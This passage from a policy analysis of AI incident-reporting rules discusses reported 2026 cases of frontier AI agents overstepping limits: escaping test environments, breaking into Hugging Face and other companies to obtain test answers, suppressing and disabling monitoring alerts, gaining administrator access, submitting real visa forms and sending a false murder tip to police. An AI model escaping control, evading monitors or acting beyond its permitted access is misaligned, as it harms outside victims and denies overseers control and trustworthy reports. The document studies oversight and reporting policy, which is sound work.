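| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the approval relied on the model using only what websites make public |
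| Google and three companies | No, on the known facts | Disputed, for the same reasons as Hugging Face | Probably | Only if Google's review covered tests run by outsiders |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the approval relied on the model staying on practice forms |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | No | No | Unclear | Probably not, unless the review claimed that tests would not affect outsiders |

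### California's answer on Hugging Face

GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require types of actual harm that did not occur, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena examine each of that clause's requirements.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got past its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and by late July no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide what they did. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and had not, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, planned for an attack on a real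 company.

They think the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of the catastrophe described in the statute. Any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk a little.

That argument is reasonable but not decisive. California has since alleged that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could do enough damage. If OpenAI's reviewers had assumed, when estimating that risk, that the agents could not leave the test environment, the attack showed that their estimate was too low, though perhaps not "materially" so. Officials would have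 had a much easier question to answer if they could have compared the attack with the company's own written estimate.

Arnold and Llerena make a related complaint about the whole clause. Officials often can't tell whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether an event shows increased risk, until they have the details a report would give them. A company that is unsure on either point can therefore decide not to report, and nobody outside will have the facts to challenge that decision.

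The other four cases do not come close to California's threshold. Nobody was injured, and the deception clause covers only deception of the developer. The model sent the false tip about the Philadelphia murder to the police rather than the developer, and Anthropic believes it was producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied to any of these events either.

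Other US laws don't fill the gap. CNA explains that all 50 states require companies to give notice when certain kinds of personal information are exposed, but no account of the five cases describes such an exposure. The federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to apply when an AI system acts by itself.

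### The European inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office even though it may not have had to. The attack arguably caused none of the harms on the Act's list, and the Commission's wider reading, which includes cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding.

OpenAI's signature on the Code of Practice gives the AI Office a better argument. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and a days-long intrusion by a company's own agents is at least a plausible example. If OpenAI realised by July 21 that its agents were responsible, its first report would have been due by July 26. The date it actually reported is therefore important, but neither GovAI nor Fischer and Presta give it.

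OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover research models before they go on the market. That would be at best a partial defence, because Arnold and Llerena attribute the attack to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one, and describe only the second as unreleased.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. So even when a company reports, the regulator may not learn what it needs to know. A threshold only determines whether a company has to report, so other rules have to specify what the report must contain. GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn across the industry.

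If the AI Office decides that the attack was a serious incident, the same reasoning would probably cover Gemini's three break-ins. It would be less likely to cover the Medicare portal incident, in which the model reached aggregate statistics and internal files but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. The visa applications and the police tip caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

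### What the federal definition and the risk review add

The federal definition covers more of these cases because it depends on whether an agent compromised its operator's limits, regardless of how much damage followed. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they gained access and attacked another company. In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill out a practice form but submitted real ones. Hoefer considers that case very similar to the control incidents the agencies describe, though the agencies have not classified it.

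The Philadelphia incident is harder to classify. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. One could call a false murder tip destructive. If it was not, the model stayed within its instructions and compromised no limit. Under this definition, a company that gives its agents looser instructions will have fewer control incidents.

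In Gemini's case, it is also unclear who the operator was. An outside laboratory ran the test, so the limits that Gemini broke may have been the laboratory's own. A rule for operators might therefore require the laboratory to report, while a rule for developers would require a report from Google, which may have learned of the break-ins later. A rule should make one of them responsible for reporting and require the other to pass on what it knows.

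In the Hugging Face attack, a review-based threshold could have required a report earlier than any of the other rules. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access. If its reviewers had given that as a reason for approving the test, the reason would have become false when the first agent reached the internet, and that alone would have required a report, before any agent had touched Hugging Face. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the internet access in time.

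The same claim would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because a model asked to look up government statistics presumably needs to visit government websites. The reviewers would have needed a narrower claim, for example that the model would use only what a website offers to the public. Staff could check that claim against the logs, but each attempt to open a page the model was not supposed to see would contradict it, even if the attempt failed. A company would want to report failed attempts only once they reached a set number, and to report the first successful one.

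A contradiction rule would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, since it seems unlikely that the risk review for a test on randomly chosen web pages included a claim about murder inquiries. A severity rule would have missed it too, because the spam filter prevented any harm.

The response rule works better here. Anthropic stopped the automated process that had sent the tip and added a further check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detected this kind of behaviour. That was a considerable change in response to events that Anthropic said had "minimal real-world impact". A rule that made such changes reportable would have covered the incident however low Anthropic had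 scored it.

The White House task force saw these events differently, describing them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic's description fits the damage, but the task force was concerned that agents had entered government websites at all. Two honest assessors could easily put the visa applications on opposite sides of a severity cut-off.

### California's suit against OpenAI

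The Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold, but the state still took legal action against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

The suit's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

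Neither claim, as IBTimes UK describes them, depends on OpenAI having broken SB 53's reporting duty. The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant per violation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of building its agents without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

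Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time he sued. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has examined it.

SB 53 also uses the phrase "loss of control" for one of its reportable events, but the event counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the complaint is accurate, a company could tell the state's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times without necessarily having had to report any of those cases under SB 53. Those cases are a stronger argument for lowering California's threshold than the Hugging Face attack alone, because the attack became public anyway.

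The penalties are small compared with those under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million for a single violation by a large developer. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000. A court might count the violations differently, and an injunction restricting OpenAI's testing would probably cost the company far more than either sum.

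*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". This objection is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Google had also broken into real companies. But it does not answer the allegations, and OpenAI had admitted to many more incidents than the other two had disclosed. OpenAI has also said that after the attack it strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

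In August, OpenAI introduced a procedure that gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm or pause the run. California alleges that on September 20 an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, a rule with a clear trigger and a short deadline failed within weeks of its introduction, even though staff did not have to write a report for anyone outside the company.

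When California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required a committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. If the agreement had also required OpenAI to tell the state when an event contradicted the committee's conclusions, it would have created a review-based threshold for one company.

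Fifteen other states have demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These demands and California's suit may produce more information about the Hugging Face attack than any incident report would have. They may also make laboratories more careful about what they tell officials, because the number OpenAI gave California's investigators is now part of the case against it.

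### Missing reviews and missing incidents

The laboratories' full risk reviews are not public, so the last column of the table of verdicts depends on guesses about what they contained. Hindsight biases those guesses in favour of the review-based threshold. Anyone who knows that an agent submitted real visa applications can easily think of a claim that the incident would have contradicted, but a reviewer writing months earlier did not know about it and might have written only that staff had taken appropriate precautions.

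There may also have been no relevant review, and a review-based threshold can't apply to a test that nobody reviewed. Both of OpenAI's incidents involved models that it was using internally, and it extended its reviews to earlier stages of development only after the July attack. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies will have a reason to do a poor one or none. This is a more serious objection than vague wording, because an official can read a vague claim and reject it.

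The five cases are also unrepresentative because all of them became public. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. Judging by California's figures, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of its own losses of control.

Even a company that searches in good faith can miss incidents. Anthropic left one set of transcripts out of its first search for agents that had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents. It found the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip only when it later looked for less serious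 events.

For the same reason, the five cases can't show how many reports each threshold would generate. All five were unusual enough to make the news, but most events that contradict a risk review would probably be more like an agent fetching a weather page. A government office could manage to read reports of more than 80 losses of control at one laboratory. But if each came with 300 near-misses, a ratio from one of the estimates Wei and Heim cite from other industries, the laboratory would have had some 24,000 more events to sort.

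## Who checks a laboratory's decision not to report

OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, but had publicly reported only about a third of them. Outsiders had little way to learn of the rest, because the company keeps the logs, applies the threshold and need not tell anyone when it decides that an event falls below it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had objected a year earlier that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but its objection is consistent with this case, in which the total emerged from an attorney general's investigation.

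A review-based threshold makes this problem worse in one respect, because the company would write the threshold as well as apply it.

### The case for the laboratory's own threshold

A laboratory's staff know which safeguards they are relying on, and officials mostly don't. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a response to this imbalance. The law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. If legislators wrote detailed rules themselves instead, the report argues, they might entrench policies that don't work by acting too early, or leave the public exposed by waiting.

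A laboratory can also tailor its own reporting threshold to the model. Suppose one company trains a coding agent on machines that should have no internet connection, while another trains a research agent that has to browse the web. A law that made all internet access reportable would catch a serious failure at the first company but produce thousands of pointless reports from the second. If the law left out internet access, officials would not hear about the first company's failure.

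Companies can also revise their thresholds faster than legislators can. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) points out that the US still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed CIRCIA. A laboratory could rewrite its threshold in an afternoon, but it could use that freedom to weaken the threshold. Requiring it to file each new version would help only if someone at the agency read the filing and could refuse it.

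Staff would probably send fewer useless reports if they reported only events that bear on a claim the reviewers relied on to approve the model. This depends on the reviewers having chosen those claims well.

These are good arguments for letting the laboratory draft the threshold, but they don't justify leaving the laboratory unsupervised. Ortega wants a government agency to check each company's case before release. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that the state must decide early how to triage incident reports.

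Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, now works for OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and says that all three did their work on it before changing jobs. The moves suggest that the pool of experts is small, and an agency that wants to question a laboratory's threshold will have to recruit from it.

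### The case for one outside standard

If every laboratory uses a different threshold, nobody can compare their reports. A laboratory that files 40 reports a year may have worse agents than one that files two, or it may have made more precise promises. This is a problem for insurers as well as regulators. Wei and Heim note that insurers could use incident data to estimate risks, but an insurer that based premiums on the number of reports might charge the most careful laboratory the most.

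Tying reporting thresholds to internal reviews may also be unfair. Two companies' agents could do the same thing, and only the company with the stricter review would face a penalty for not reporting it.

In November 2026, a four-person panel appointed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards that every AI company must follow, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has likewise called for a single authoritative system for classifying incidents, with some allowance for the needs of different fields.

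The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for clearly scoped definitions that companies can apply consistently. It wants legislators to base the definitions on evidence about kinds of harm, tie them to concrete thresholds or categories, and consult the companies that will have to comply. It warns that vaguer criteria would make reports impossible to compare and reduce people's confidence in the data.

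This argument against vague laws also counts against thresholds that each laboratory writes alone. Two laboratories could each make specific claims and still produce reports that can't be compared. A shared report form would help a little. If every report had to state which claim failed, how often the laboratory expected it to fail and how many runs the laboratory examined, officials could at least see why one laboratory reported more than another.

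The Forum's solution for near-misses is less convincing. It worries that a broad reporting duty would discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily, especially if warning a competitor could itself trigger a duty to report. It says its members' sharing agreement has already led to concrete safety improvements. But so far the members share only with each other, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. If near-misses went only through this channel, a government might never learn that a laboratory had approved a model for a false reason.

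The main objection to a common standard is that nobody yet knows how to write one. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, and that OpenAI's proposal would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop them later with the companies it measures. A standard written that way might not be independent of those companies. These problems are a reason to start with events that are easy to recognise, such as a theft of model weights, rather than go without a common standard.

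### How a strict review produces more reports

A calculation shows how much a company could gain from a lax review. Suppose two laboratories each make 2,000 agent runs a week, and at both, agents act outside their projects in an average of 5 of every 10,000 runs. Each laboratory should then expect one violation a week.

The careful laboratory claimed a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the lax one claimed at most 1 in 1,000. Each then chose the lowest weekly count that would give it less than a 2% chance of a false alarm if its actual rate equaled the maximum it claimed. That count is two for the careful laboratory and six for the lax one.

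| | Careful laboratory | Lax laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed rate | At most 1 in 10,000 runs | At most 1 in 1,000 runs |
| Reports at | 2 or more violations a week | 6 or more violations a week |
| Actual average | 1 violation a week | 1 violation a week |
| Expected reports | About 14 a year | About 1 every 32 years |

The careful laboratory's reports are correct, since its agents are five times less reliable than it claimed. The lax laboratory also follows its own standard by not reporting. But an official who saw only the reports would investigate the wrong company, or at least only one of the two.

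A lax claim carries some risk, because a laboratory's leaders might refuse to approve an agent that breaks its limits once in every 1,000 runs. That risk is small if they want to approve the agent anyway.

A laboratory's candour about risks can also be used against it in court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how the state's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A good risk review should contain findings like these, but the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited both in a case that accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety.

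A company's lawyers might conclude that it should write less down, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. It alleges that the company refused to detail "the full universe of incidents" it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the claims succeed, withholding information will look riskier, but only for companies that are investigated.

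### What GovAI recommends

GovAI published the most complete list of reforms in September 2026, in a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near-misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
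5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which are limits on the legal consequences of reporting
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree most directly about near-miss reporting. A compromise based on the nuclear rules would require reports only for near-misses that expose a serious gap in the safety analysis. This would settle part of the disagreement, because the Forum would get a narrower duty and GovAI would get reports of the near-misses most likely to reveal a failed safeguard.

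The recommendation on tracing agents matters because victims are sometimes the first to notice an incident. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If a victim can't tell whose agent broke in, it doesn't know which company to warn. But better tracing won't help if the victim doesn't notice the break-in, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* says that some of the organisations that AI models broke into last summer never did.

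GovAI's list does not specify who should write the threshold or how anyone would review a decision not to report. Several other measures could fill that gap.

### A common minimum, and approval of the rest

The simplest protection against a lax review is a list of events that every laboratory must report, whatever the result of its review. The laboratory's own threshold would add other events to that list. CSET proposes a similar combination of mandatory reporting for certain incidents, voluntary reporting for others, and a channel for reports from the public.

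A common minimum can include rates as well as single events. If the law made both laboratories in the example report any week with three or more violations, the lax one would send about four reports a year instead of one every 32 years. The careful one would still send about 14, so the penalty for strictness would only shrink. The lax laboratory could also respond by loosening its agents' limits so that fewer actions counted as violations.

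Newsom's panel wants California to expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting" with legislators, who can introduce bills from December 7. But the panel considered only catastrophic risks, so its proposals would probably not cover the death of the clinic patient after a model misread a label.

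Regulators could also approve each laboratory's threshold, as the NRC approves the limits in a nuclear plant's licence. An agency could then send back a claim such as "access is appropriately controlled" and ask for one that an event could disprove. It could also ask the lax laboratory why it expected ten times as many violations as its competitor.

How well approval works depends on the agency's staff. Khan makes this point about the mandatory safety tests in OpenAI's proposed law. The federal testers could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the company could release the model. Under similar terms, many thresholds would take effect because the agency ran out of time. A better default would be a strict temporary threshold, perhaps one that made every violation reportable until the agency decided. The company would then have a reason to submit a clear proposal, and the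 agency would not have to rush.

Khan also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, which here would usually be the laboratory. US agencies normally guard against this by publishing proposed rules and inviting comments. That process takes months, and a laboratory would not want to publish details of its monitoring that an attacker could use. An agency could consult the public on general principles for thresholds and keep each company's specific thresholds confidential.

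### A log of unreported events

The only way to check whether a company applies a reporting rule honestly is for someone to see the events it did not report. This is true whether the rule is a common minimum or an approved threshold.

A law could require each laboratory to keep a log of events that staff considered and judged not reportable. Each entry would only need to record what happened and when, which claims in the review it might have affected, who made the decision and why. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would support such a log, though the log would also record the reasoning behind each decision. An engineer who has to write and sign "this does not contradict our claim about the monitor" will probably think harder than one who can close the alert without explanation.

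The log should also cover decisions that no human made. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to the models. If an AI monitor dismisses an alert and nobody reviews the dismissal, the monitor has in effect decided not to report. Staff can't write a reason for every dismissal, but the company could keep the alerts and have people examine a random sample.

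The California complaint alleges that groups of OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An internal incident like this may have no outside victim to complain, so a regulator might learn of it only from the company's records or staff.

A log can't include events that nobody detected. It is also another document that plaintiffs can demand, so a company might write bland entries. A log that only the company reads would do little except perhaps improve its staff's habits.

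### Auditors who can read the log

Existing audit plans mostly don't address this problem. Khan notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan suggests that companies also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could check what they left out. Laboratories could file the log in the same way.

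An auditor could read a random sample of the log instead of every entry. Suppose the log has thousands of entries and 3% of them are incidents the company should have reported. If the auditor reads 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 95%. If only 1 entry in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a company that habitually under-reports but could easily miss one serious incident that it buried, so the auditor should also read every entry about stolen weights, outside systems or disabled monitoring.

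Auditors hired by the laboratories have their own conflict of interest, because an auditor who tells a regulator that a client hid incidents may lose that client. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". His testimony is persuasive partly because METR is one of the organisations under that pressure.

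Newsom's panel proposes to license auditors and revoke licences from those who lack independence or expertise. It also asks California to consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. Assignment is probably the stronger measure, because an auditor the company can't replace has less to lose by finding fault. The state has already passed two laws that could support this. Random Length News describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently itself than by building a private industry to do it.

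Independent auditors still need a way to make a company act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). For incident reporting, the most useful tool would be a rule requiring auditors to tell the regulator directly about any event the company should have reported. Under the White House Accord, auditors report to the company's board, and the company does not have to publish the results.

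### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that never reached the log. SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, and Newsom's panel would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors may run or review the tests in which agents misbehave, and someone who resigns over an incident loses employee status just when they are most likely to speak.

Congress might also act on this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that favours stronger AI safety rules, sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could each attract very large bipartisan majorities. He admits that the evidence for this is not yet clear. If President Trump vetoed the bills, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him.

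Whistleblowers can report only what they know. The California complaint alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A protected employee might have warned the state in time if staff noticed the signs and ignored them, but not if nobody noticed them.

A written threshold would make whistleblowing easier. An employee could point to a claim in the risk review and a log that contradicts it, rather than having to defend their own judgement that an incident was "serious" against the company's. That would be a much simpler case for the employee to make, and a simpler one for the regulator to check.

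### Penalties for deciding late

Even a 48-hour deadline does little if a company can put off the committee meeting that starts the clock.

Legislators could instead limit the time for the decision itself. For example, a company might have 72 hours from the first credible alert to decide whether an event is reportable. If it had not decided by then, the event would automatically count as reportable. A company that wanted more time could send a short provisional notice. It would face a penalty for each day it neither decided nor reported.

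A company could most easily get around this rule by quickly deciding that the event is not reportable. The rule therefore has to penalize unreasonable decisions as well as late ones. The paper that Noam Kolt led for IAPS recommends sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and argues that they would push companies to set up proper reporting procedures. Limiting sanctions to negligence and deceit would protect engineers who made an honest mistake in a hard case. It would also make the log more useful to companies, because one accused of negligence could use it to show what it knew and why it decided as it did.

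A reporting deadline that runs from the first alert would not have prevented most of the delay in the Australian and Philadelphia cases, and a company worried about the deadline could search its logs less often. The law would also have to require regular searches, and an auditor would have to confirm that they happened.

### Limits on liability for early reporters

The opposite approach is to reduce the legal risk of reporting. In November 2026, officials on Trump's Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to relax their policies on legal liability for cybersecurity incidents, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. They asked agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer. This account comes from one unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث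 الأمن السيبراني*. According to the official, the task force thought that the standards agencies use to decide when to act against a company might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information.

The advice was a change of tone from October, when the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The two positions conflict if agencies forgive the incident itself, but not if a company stays responsible for the damage and faces no additional consequences for reporting it. Shorouk News' account does not specify which the task force meant, or whether a company would have to report promptly to benefit.

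IAPS suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. This would remove a reason to stay silent while preserving the incentive to prevent incidents. If agencies also excused the damage itself, a company that carelessly broke into a hospital's server could avoid paying for the harm by reporting it the next morning. Khan notes that even OpenAI's proposal rejects a blanket safe harbour for severe harms, and thinks liability for those harms would give the other obligations consequences.

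A sensible safe harbour might bar an agency from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it, but let the agency prove its case from logs and witnesses. It should not protect a report that was late or left out something important. OpenAI would have gained little from such a rule in California, because it gave the figure of 80 to investigators already looking into the attack. But the rule might have made OpenAI more willing to report some of those incidents earlier.

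Federal advice also can't protect a company from everyone, because agencies' enforcement policies do not generally bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. California sued OpenAI the same month. Only a law could give companies wider protection, and Representative Moran's bill would provide some by restricting how others may use a company's reports.

Twelve months may be too short to change what companies do. If the protection is permanent for any incident that a company reports within the year, it could work as the kind of pilot that GovAI recommends. If agencies only delay action for a year, a candid report sent in the eleventh month could become evidence in the thirteenth, and a company's lawyers would probably advise it to wait.
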